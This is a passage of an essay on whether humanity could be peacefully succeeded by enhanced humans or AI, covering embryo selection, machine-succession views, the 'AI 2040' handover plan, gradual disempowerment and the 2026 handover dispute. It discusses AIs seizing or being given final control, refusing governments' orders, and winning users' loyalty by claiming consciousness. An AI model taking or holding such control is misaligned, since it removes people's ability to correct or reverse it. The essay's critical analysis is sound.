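Agar later turned against the more radical kinds of enhancement. In a 2013 article he argued that they might create "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours. Most people think that a stone has no moral status and that a mouse has some. We may not torture mice for fun, but many of us accept killing them to develop a medicine. Persons have a higher status, so we may not use them in this way. Agar saw no reason why ours should be the highest status possible. If a higher one is possible, post-persons might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people when enough was at stake for them, as we sacrifice mice. He concluded that we should avoid creating them, because the people already here could lose a great deal and nobody is wronged by not coming into existence.

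Buchanan argued in 2009 that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can understand reasons and answer for what he does is a person, and doing these things better does not make him more of one. We already think this way about each other, since we don't think a brilliant judge has a stronger right to life than the man who cleans her court. Agar could reply that we have only ever compared people within the human range, and that a mouse could not imagine what it lacks. But he cannot say what the further capacity would be, and until someone can, Buchanan's view is more plausible.

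People could keep equal status and still lose the right to run their own lives. Daniel Wikler, one of Buchanan's co-authors, pointed out that adults have this right because they are competent enough for the society they live in, and that we deny it to children without thinking their lives worth less. If altered people redesigned contracts, medicine and voting to suit their own abilities, an ordinary adult might be as unable to manage as a ten-year-old is now. His rulers could keep him alive and treat him well while taking over his money and medical decisions for his own good.

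The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears that if we stop treating humanity as the basis of equal dignity, some people will lose theirs. Bostrom objects that one group can gain moral status without another losing it, as happened when Western societies extended it to women, men without property and people who are not white. That is a good answer to the claim that the loss is inevitable. But in those cases, the people who already had power decided whether to include others. Ordinary people living among posthumans might have to ask posthumans to recognize their moral status.

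Peace would depend more on what altered people believed about their moral status than on whether they were right. If Buchanan is right but Agar persuades them, unaltered people will bear the consequences of their mistake.

### Keeping up with other people's children

Families can each choose freely and still leave everyone with little alternative. Suppose an enhancement's only benefit is to put a child ahead of others in the contest for good schools and jobs. His family loses 1 unit by using it, counting money, trouble and medical risk. A child who is ahead gains 3 units, and a child who is behind loses 3. The table shows the result for each of two families.

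| | Second family declines | Second family enhances |
|---|---|---|
| First family declines | First 0, second 0 | First −3, second +2 |
| First family enhances | First +2, second −3 | First −1, second −1 |

The first family does better by enhancing, whatever the second family does. Enhancing gives it +2 instead of 0 if the second declines, and −1 instead of −3 if the second enhances. The second family reasons the same way, so both enhance and end up with −1, when both could have had 0 by declining. Neither has threatened the other, and each would make the same choice again.

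The result depends on what kind of benefit people are buying. Let *a* be the advantage over others, *b* the benefit that a child would enjoy even if everyone had it, and *c* the cost. A family gains by enhancing, whatever the other does, if a + b is greater than c. Both are worse off once both have enhanced if b is less than c. The trap therefore exists whenever

b < c < a + b

Protection against diabetes is nearly all *b*, because one child's avoiding the disease doesn't make another child worse off. Extra height is mostly *a*, because a boy who gains five centimetres is no more likely to make the basketball team if all the other boys gain five too. Intelligence is a mixture of both, since it helps people compete for university places, but a more intelligent population might also cure more diseases. If that benefit is large enough, there is no trap.

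In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) complains that embryo-screening companies already press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't buy. Countries could also face competitive pressure. Annas and colleagues cite Gregory Stock, who supports enhancement and thinks a treaty against it would be unenforceable because every nation would have an economic reason to break it and capture the market.

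Competition over schooling suggests how hard it is to escape a competitive trap. South Korea's military government banned most private tutoring in 1980, partly because parents were exhausting themselves to keep up with one another. Many families broke the ban, and the constitutional court struck it down in 2000. About four in five South Korean schoolchildren now take private lessons. To escape the trap, people must somehow restrain one another, and a law that does so uses force against those who would rather go ahead.

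None of this makes the change violent, but it does leave people less room to refuse. Parents who decline an enhancement give up very little when one child in a hundred has it, but when ninety-nine in a hundred do, teachers and employers may assume their child has it too. A close-knit community such as the Amish might still be able to refuse, because its members mostly work for one another.

### Embryo selection and editing in 2026

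Couples who use IVF often have several embryos to choose from. Clinics have long tested embryos for extra chromosomes and for diseases caused by a single gene. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many gene variants, in 2021. In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, Porneso (2026), a genetics researcher, explains that a typical variant for height adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre.

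Live Science (2026) names Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as companies that sell this kind of selection. Nucleus advertised on the New York subway in 2025. Its price was $8,999 for up to 20 embryos, according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* (2025). The company says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

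The likely gain is easy to estimate. A score that explains a share R² of the differences in a trait across the population varies only about half as much among one couple's embryos, because brothers and sisters share so many variants. The best of *n* embryos should therefore beat their average by

gain = i × √(R²/2) × standard deviation of the trait

where *i* is how far the highest of *n* random draws usually lies above the average, in standard deviations. Porneso puts R² at about 10 per cent for a typical trait. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points.

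| Embryos | *i* | Gain in IQ if R² is 10% | Gain in IQ if R² is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 points | 15.4 points |

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo would be about 7 points above the average, which requires a predictor with an R² near 20 per cent. Real couples will usually gain less than any of these figures, because the embryo with the best score often fails to become a baby.

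Researchers disagree about how well the scores work within families, which is what matters when choosing among embryos. Emily Merchant, a historian of science, writes in UC Davis's letters and science magazine that the latest score for years of education accounts for about 15 per cent of the differences among unrelated white Americans, but only 5 per cent among siblings and almost none among people of colour. Much of the score's apparent predictive power therefore comes from the homes people grow up in. Scores for intelligence itself may do better. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on two groups of siblings and found evidence of direct genetic effects that carry over to other ancestries.

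Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* correctly objects that intelligence has no major genetic markers, but many small effects can add up, as they do for height. Porneso's better reason for doubt is that companies base their genetic scores on people born two or more generations ago, and the effects of variants change with circumstances. For example, a score for educational success based on sixteenth-century women would predict nothing today.

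Polygenic screening shows somewhat more promise for diseases. Porneso thinks a strong score could cut the risk of type 2 diabetes by up to 15 per cent, but the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that the evidence did not support the screening's accuracy, safety or clinical value.

Selection can only pick a child the couple might have had anyway. Editing could go further, because it can add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, which cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to mend the break. A court later found there was a third child, and he spent three years in prison.

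Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University tried a gentler method called base editing, which changes single letters of DNA. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes the biologist Alexis Komor calling the work "a gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". Egli disagreed because the method could poison embryos, a risk he thinks nobody should take without a medical need. The team's first draft, in June 2026, reported no large deletions. By the time *Nature* published the study in September, the team had found some, though far fewer than with CRISPR. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) adds that the intended edit reached every cell in some embryos, but unintended changes often differed from cell to cell. Egli concludes that embryo editing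 is not yet safe for clinical use.

American law is far stricter on editing embryos than on selecting them. Companies openly sell polygenic scores to parents, but federal law prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. *Heritable human genome editing* discusses the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty that forbids any intervention aimed at changing the genes of a person's descendants.

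Some investors still back research on embryo editing. The start-up Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman, has raised about $30 million to study editing embryos to prevent severe inherited disease, according to Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo Editing Startup Preventive*. Its founder says it has no plans to implant an edited embryo. A reporter told KQED that the company was considering doing its research abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where editing embryos is legal.

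All this is a very long way from a new species. About one American birth in forty follows IVF. If all those couples had ten embryos and chose for intelligence, the average IQ of American newborns would rise by little more than a tenth of a point. Egli's team changed single letters in three genes. Humans and chimpanzees differ at some 35 million letters, though most of those differences probably do nothing. Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who works for Herasight, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". He puts more hope in growing eggs from ordinary body cells, which would give couples far more embryos. But choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten would only about double the gain. At 11 points a generation, a family would need more than a century to raise its average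 IQ by 45 points, which would make its descendants about as clever as the cleverest people alive today.

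## Could people hand the world over to machines without violence?

Altering human beings takes generations, while AI systems improve noticeably within a year. Most people who expect humanity to have a successor this century therefore expect it to be a machine. Some think machines should inherit the world as children do from their parents, and others want people to deliberately give authority to AI systems they trust. People might also lose control without ever deciding to give it up.

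### Machines as heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea of inheritance its usual name with the title of *Mind Children* (1988). He expected people to benefit from intelligent machines for a time, until the machines left to live on their own and "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". In *Robot* (1999) he predicted that companies run by robots would drive out those with human staff, and that governments would tax the robot companies and give people the money. A country could introduce these payments by gradually lowering the pension age to birth. Engineers would build obedience to law into every machine on Earth, and machines that wanted to live without such laws would have to go into space. People on Earth would then have to trust their law-abiding machines to keep the others away.

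The economist Robin Hanson relies more on property than on taxes to support people. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines that scanned copies of human brains, running on computers, take over nearly all work, and that their economy doubles in size about once a month. Ordinary people can no longer earn a wage, so they live on what they own. If their shares keep pace with that economy, $10,000 becomes about $41 million in a year, but people who own nothing gain nothing from this growth. Hanson points out that workers today could rob pensioners but don't. He expects the copies to leave retired humans' property alone too, because they will need the same laws to protect their own property from one another.

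Pensioners are a favourable example for Hanson's argument, since they vote and many of the workers are their children. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asian minority and gave away their shops, even though other Ugandans also owned property and might have worried about the precedent. Hanson's argument works best if the machines depend on one legal system that treats humans and machines alike. If the machines could easily tell humans from machines, they could keep the law for themselves and drop it for humans.

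Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by trial and reward, urged people in a 2023 talk to "prepare for, but not fear" humanity's succession by machines. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it is inevitable.

1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can settle for everyone how the world should work.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
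3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

The fourth step is a tendency with many exceptions, since in most countries the cleverest people work for somebody else. The first step is also a problem for anyone who wants a fair succession, because if nobody can speak for humanity, nobody can consent on its behalf. Even if all four steps are right, they don't establish whether the machines would gain power by trade, inheritance or war.

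Dan Faggella, who organised the New York gathering of successionists, would hand the world over only to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants governments to coordinate so that companies do not race to build an unworthy one. His view is more demanding than Sutton's, but someone would have to judge which machines are worthy, and people who disagree about what makes a life valuable will disagree about that too.

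The comparison with children makes all these transfers sound gentler than they might be. Parents choose to have children and leave them only what the parents own. But a few thousand people are building the machines, and most of the other eight billion have human heirs in mind.

### Giving AI authority on purpose

The most detailed plan for a deliberate handover is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six people named on it, thinks that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under the present race, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, summarises the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

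1. In the late 2020s the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s companies train stronger systems, under a ceiling that the two countries raise together.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as able as the most gifted humans. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably want what people intend.
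4. Around 2040, once they are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the "sovereignty layer".

The sovereignty layer is the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of taking power by force. Humans keep the policy layer, which covers nearly everything politicians argue about now. A president would still set taxes, but if he attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse to obey him.

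Until 2040, inspections keep the peace without requiring the two countries to trust each other, because each can see what the other's chips are doing. China might still hide 1.5 per cent of its chips and train a military AI on them, but the authors calculate that gaining a decisive advantage this way would take more than a decade. They also expect any treaty to weaken over time. They want the handover to happen before either problem becomes a serious danger, because by then the remaining risks come from people, who might cheat or start a war.

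The plan addresses killing much better than consent. American voters approve each step, helped by AI forecasters they have learned to trust, but Chinese citizens have no comparable vote. Alexander describes all other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which follow the rules in return for data centres and a share of the new wealth. That share could be very large, since in the scenario a payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A poor country would find this hard to refuse, and it is unclear what would happen to a country that refused and then tried to make its own chips.

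It is also unclear whether people could take the sovereignty layer back. Suppose that in 2060 a newly elected American government wants its missiles returned. The AI must decide whether the request is legitimate or the beginning of a coup, and nobody can overrule it. If it always returns the missiles when an elected government asks, it offers no protection from an elected tyrant. If it sometimes refuses, voters have lost their power to reverse the handover. People might also go on to hand over more. One author wrote, in a discussion of *AI 2040*, that by the time of its epilogue people should mostly be handing things off to the AIs.

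Alexander defended handover in general in *Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, which he takes to be the view that AI should rule even if it tramples on human interests. Under handover, people still put their own interests first but conclude that aligned AIs in positions of control would serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible and describes five forms of handover, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

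The first name presumably refers to Turkey, where the army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. An AI on that model would leave politics to people and step in when they endangered the constitution. A President Claude (Claude is Anthropic's AI model) would run a government, and a parliament of angels would divide authority among many good AIs. Philosophers use "night watchman" for a state that protects people from violence and theft and does little else, and Plan A's sovereignty layer is close to this.

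Turkey's experience is discouraging. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and after the first coup the new rulers hanged the prime minister. The officers believed they were defending the constitution. A guardian has to decide for itself when what it guards is in danger, so even a well-meaning one can use force against people who thought they were only governing. An AI might judge better than the officers did, but it would face the same kind of decision.

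In the fifth form, which Teslo understands Alexander to favour, people build an AI with godlike powers, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Such an AI could prevent every war. It would have no need to hurt dissenters, because they could not threaten it, but they could live as they wished only if it allowed them to. The outcome would depend on the alignment test people carried out beforehand. Alexander writes that we would determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI was aligned, but a small group of engineers and officials would run the test, and the rest of humanity would have to live with any mistake they made.

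Whether people can consent also depends on how long they have to decide. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* notes that a government, a coalition or humanity as a whole might hand over control, and that the most likely reason would be fear of a rogue AI or of a rival about to build one. Plan A allows more than a decade for debate and testing, but in an emergency a president might have only a weekend. A handover made that quickly could be bloodless even though hardly anyone had agreed to it.

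### Losing control a little at a time

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could hand the world over to machines without anyone deciding to. They observe that firms and governments serve people partly because they need them. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice also give people influence, but that influence depends on institutions needing their cooperation. If machines can do everything people do for these institutions, the institutions lose much of their reason to care what people want.

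The change starts in the economy. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI has lower costs, so its competitors must do the same or lose business. Later the firm replaces the managers who decided what to buy and whom to hire, because waiting for their answers slows it down. No step requires anyone to wish people harm. AI companies have already handed some of their own work to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026.

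People can lose influence over the state in this way without becoming poorer. Suppose workers earn 60 units a year, machines earn 40 for their owners, and the government taxes both at the same rate. Suppose also that wages stay the same while machine income doubles every five years.

| Year | Wages | Machine income | Workers' share of tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 60 | 80 | 43% |
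| 10 | 60 | 160 | 27% |
| 15 | 60 | 320 | 16% |
| 20 | 60 | 640 | 9% |
| 25 | 60 | 1,280 | 4% |

At the start, a general strike would cost the government well over half its revenue. After 25 years, it would cost less than a twentieth, provided the machines could run without the strikers. The workers would be as well off as ever, but the government could ignore them.

Culture changes at the same time. Until now, ideas have needed people to carry them, so a way of life that ruined everyone who adopted it tended to die out. AI systems can now write songs and news, and keep lonely people company. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that ideas could then spread because they suit machines, or the firms that run them, even if they are bad for people. A generation that grows up with AI friends may also find it normal to give AIs property or votes.

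The state changes last, partly because law slows it down. Soldiers and police have often protected people from their rulers by refusing to shoot. In Manila in 1986, much of Marcos's army defected to the protesters. Replacing soldiers with drones could remove this protection, because drones have no relatives in the crowd. Swedish campaigners for universal suffrage around 1900 used the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun", because a country that conscripted poor men found it awkward to deny them the vote. A government that needs neither military service nor taxes from its citizens could keep holding elections but give the results less weight.

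These changes reinforce one another. Firms that have grown rich on AI can pay for lobbying and the culture that makes AI popular. A government that fears falling behind its rivals will remove rules that slow these firms down. The paper stresses that this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

Oil states are the nearest precedent. In Equatorial Guinea, oil revenue made the ruling family very rich after the 1990s, while most people stayed poor and had no way to remove the president. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. The difference suggests that a people with strong institutions can keep control of wealth their labour did not produce. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its schools, pay most of its other taxes and defend its border, so Norway does not show whether a people could keep control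 if their government did not need them at all.

Some researchers doubt that people would drift into such a position if they had capable AI advisers. If everyone had a loyal adviser much wiser than any human, it could warn them early, and people would still own the machines and could vote to tax them. This is a good reason to think people could avoid the outcome, but a weaker reason to expect that they would, because a warning does not help a firm that will go bankrupt if it alone keeps its human managers. The families who enhance their children only to keep up with their neighbours face the same problem, and they may understand it well.

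A commenter on *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* imagines the mildest version, in which AIs gain legal rights and lawfully acquire most of the wealth, political power and social status, while humans continue to thrive. Another commenter, on *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI*, expects humans to become "old" and obsolete, and is not sure that people should fight it.

This route passes the test of no killing, at least as long as people still get food and water. It also needs no more force than governments already use to collect taxes and protect property. People do agree to a cheaper accountant, a charming companion and a safer car, but nobody ever asks them whether they want the result, which is losing control of the world. Someone who refuses can go on hiring human accountants, but cannot keep the influence they had when the world needed people. The danger is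 greatest at the end of the process. If wages disappear and those in charge knowingly let people starve because they are no longer useful, the route fails the test of no killing.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In November 2026 the argument over handover moved from specialist forums into the newspapers. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, published her essay on the 11th. She quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying. Teslo replies that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or where most of humanity would consent to it. She also finds it odd that people building AI who warn of extinction say so little about the future they are taking that risk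 for.

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Williams cites her figure to support his claim that handover is mainstream there, though extremely unpopular with the public. The figure is one newcomer's impression, not a survey result. "Some version" is broad enough to include the man she quotes, who expects a handover but does not want one.

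On 25 November the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic want superintelligent AI to make some of the decisions that humans make now, and that critics feared people would gradually lose their free will as a result. Dario Amodei, the company's head, called it absurd to attribute any surrender of free will to him. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei thinks no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Amodei accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it carry out a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

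The Straits Times set his denial beside two of his earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and that "they'll be ordering humans or other AI systems around". In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Neither remark shows that his denial was insincere. He could predict that AI systems would lead and still oppose it, and the second remark fits his distinction between tasks and government, because performing surgery, for example, is a task.

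Critics have somewhat better evidence about the company. A 2023 slide that came out in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Parekh, co-founder Tom Brown spoke of an expected "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover, and says that other leaders of the company have been much more explicit. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that Amodei's denial matches everything else he has said in public, and doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval. Amodei could be telling the truth about his own views even if some of his colleagues hope for a handover.

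The distinction between tasks and government is also harder to keep in practice than in an essay. An official might have to approve an AI's decisions on disability benefits. If she spends two minutes on each, she can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If the system makes 24,000 decisions a day, she can check one in a hundred, and she probably relies on the system to choose which one, even though she still has the legal authority to decide. Amodei sees a version of this problem in his own industry. He said in the same week that Claude could not safely build one frontier model after another fully autonomously, but he did not say where the limit should be.

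Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that Amodei wants democratic processes to govern AI, yet no electorate voted to build a general substitute for human labour. Lovely doubts that any would. In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have a say in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its values, but he said he would not do this now because legislation is too slow. In September, he told CBS that he would favour some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which would take years to arrange. Lovely's argument is strong as a complaint about consent, but it applies equally to every other company in the AI race and to most earlier inventions, although inventors did not usually warn that their inventions might kill everyone.

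Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, rejects even a benevolent ruler. He thinks every mind, human or artificial, is a coalition of conflicting wills, so no AI could be perfectly aligned even with itself, let alone with everyone else. He concludes that a single authority over all humanity would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist. He writes, "I do not consent." If he means it, and many people share his view, a handover could stay peaceful only if they were free to refuse it or if no one ever had to deal with them.

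OpenAI's leaders have publicly opposed handover. Sam Altman called it a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. He also said that asking people to give up all agency and control in exchange for a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch". Alexandr Wang of Meta said much the same. Amodei replied that unnamed rivals repeat such slogans without changing their products. He has a point, because OpenAI is also building systems that do more and more without supervision.

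Some OpenAI staff sound different from Altman. An employee who writes as "roon" observed that opposing handoff in principle is easy, but that organisations keep coming round to hastening the machine future, whatever their original goal, because doing so has been the best predictor of success. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wants people to keep control by having aligned AIs monitor the others, so that misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. He thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. His plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that he does not know a good way to set one.

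Mowshowitz concludes that every plan he knows of for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge would either fall apart or involve something worse than handover. The only alternative he accepts is not building superintelligence. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives part of the reason. As AI systems improve, people who insist on making decisions themselves fall further behind those who let AIs decide, and beyond some level of ability people can no longer control the AIs anyway. Redwood therefore treats deference as a main strategy and tries to make it safer, for instance by deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires.

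People have searched seriously for a stable alternative for only a few years, so the claim that none exists is still weakly supported. But it exposes a weakness in the public denials, because Altman and Amodei both say that people should stay in control while trying to build machines that would be very hard to control. Unless one of them explains how to do both, their denials are evidence only of what they want. Plan A at least shows what a slower path could look like, although it also ends in a handover.

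### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit explains successionism as a way to relieve painful thoughts about AI, mainly among the people who build it. Most of them know the argument that minds far more powerful than ours would be hard to control, yet they are helping to create such minds, and almost everyone wants to see themselves as heroes. Even without a catastrophe, it is sad to think that machines will outdo us at everything we are proud of. People also like to be on the winning side, and they have learned from two centuries of rising prosperity that technology is good.

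Kulveit thinks people relieve these tensions with stories assembled from old material. They can dwell on human cruelty, which makes the loss of humanity seem less bad, or on the moral worth of AIs, which makes replacement seem just. They can also call the outcome destiny. Kulveit adds that fragments of Nietzsche's thought and Italian fascism are circulating again because people who know fascists only as cartoon villains don't recognise the ideas. AI systems might spread the stories too, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious and talks of partnership can win its users' attention and loyalty.

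This account fits some of the evidence. Kulveit predicts that the pull is stronger the closer a person is to the work, and Teslo's estimate is higher for people inside the companies, though that may also be because people who already like the idea are more likely to take such jobs. Other evidence fits less well. The employee who told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome sounds resigned rather than heroic. Roon's explanation, that organisations which serve the machine future succeed, does not depend on inner tension. And Moravec published his version in 1988, when very few researchers felt guilty about ending the world.

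Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he explains its spread without relying on that judgment, and he is right to keep the two questions separate. Someone could explain fear of AI in the same way, since it is flattering to know a terrible secret that the public has missed. If such an explanation were enough to refute a belief, it would refute both sides. A comforting belief can be true, as when a patient is relieved to hear that a lump is harmless and a biopsy confirms it.

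A belief's appeal affects how much weight to give the people who hold it. The agreement of a hundred developers is evidence for succession if they examined the arguments separately, but if they accept it because it eases their worries, their agreement is little more evidence than one developer's would be. Sutton's four steps then have to be justified without their support.

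## Would humanity and a stronger successor have reasons to fight?

Around 2008 Hugo de Garis predicted in *The Artilect War* that people would go to war over a handover, whereas most plans for one assume that people will go along with it. De Garis was building artificial brains at a Chinese university, and he expected engineers to make "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. He thought humanity would then divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects and see this almost as a religious duty, and Terrans, who fear that artilects would exterminate people as pests. Terrans would also treat as enemies a third group, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves, much as Annas and his co-authors expected ordinary people to treat altered humans.

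He thought the war would come about in five steps.

1. Household robots get cleverer every year, and people ask whether to set a limit.
2. Political parties form around the question.
3. As the robots approach human intelligence, opponents assassinate the heads of robot companies and burn their factories.
4. Terrans realise that they cannot win once artilects exist, so they seize power and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs.
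5. The Cosmists have seen this coming and strike back.

De Garis estimated that the deaths would number in the billions by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million deaths), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). Three points are a poor basis for a forecast, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, although weapons have become far more destructive. He also reported that his audiences split roughly evenly on whether humanity should build artilects, but people who attend a talk about godlike machines are not typical. The fourth step of his forecast is the most interesting because it does not depend on the death estimate or the audience split.

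In an October 2026 essay, Torres argued that *AI 2040* does not address how the change from human to AI rule would unfold. Torres claims that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want a superintelligence to take over, and that people who reject its rule would resist it. Supporters of the plan might answer that people will accept it once they understand what it offers, but Torres finds this highly dubious. Torres presents resistance as a hypothesis about what might happen and advocates only debate and persuasion.

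### How many people would refuse?

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,000 registered US voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In the survey, 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

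Much of this opposition is conditional. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave 2,000 adults a description of superhuman AI and the arguments for and against it. Thirty per cent said that nobody should ever develop it, but another 34 per cent would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 per cent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed preferred measures for deploying AI safely to an outright ban or a hands-off approach. People who take these middle positions might accept a successor that had passed enough tests.

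People might still refuse to let a stronger successor rule them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that eight in ten of 2,140 adults thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. A government that gave an AI the final say over its nuclear weapons would be giving up that control.

But when pollsters ask directly about AI rule, the answers depend heavily on the question. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) covers 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. According to The Washington Times (2025), the question began "If AI continues to improve" and described a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most policy decisions. Forty-one per cent supported this and 49 per cent opposed it. Thirty-five per cent would let an AI control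 the world's largest militaries, with the stated aim of reducing deaths in war.

Both questions encourage people to say yes, since one assumes that AI will get better and the other promises fewer deaths. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults about more familiar decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. For each, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. The researchers recruited people online and not at random, but the gap between the two polls is too large for that to explain all of it. Voters disappointed with politicians may like the idea of replacing them and still want a person to decide on their own mortgage.

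There is less evidence from outside the United States. In a survey of 1,052 people in 68 countries, reported in *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, nearly 38 per cent believed that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. The organisers also found that 28 per cent thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated that this would lead to a better outcome, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*. It is therefore too strong to claim that practically everybody rejects rule by AI, although a majority probably does.

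Rejecting something in a survey is also different from fighting it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. Two-thirds of the adults in the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey expected someone to build superhuman AI, so many of its opponents may be resigned to it.

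The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, are a useful precedent. They had wide local support and killed a mill owner. The government sent some 12,000 soldiers against them, made machine-breaking a capital crime and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The violence never became a civil war, because most people who disliked the machines stayed at home. A movement against AI rule could be larger, since AI threatens every trade at once and even one percent of humanity would be 83 million people.

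### Why a declining side might attack first

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments ever fight. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division it would produce. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country that is losing strength might accept a deal if it could trust its rising neighbour to honour it. But the neighbour will later be strong enough to demand more, and no court can hold it to its word. The declining country may therefore attack while it can still win, even if neither side hates the other or has misjudged the odds.

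German generals reasoned this way in 1914, when they expected Russia to become too strong to defeat by about 1917, and so do the Terrans in de Garis's fourth step.

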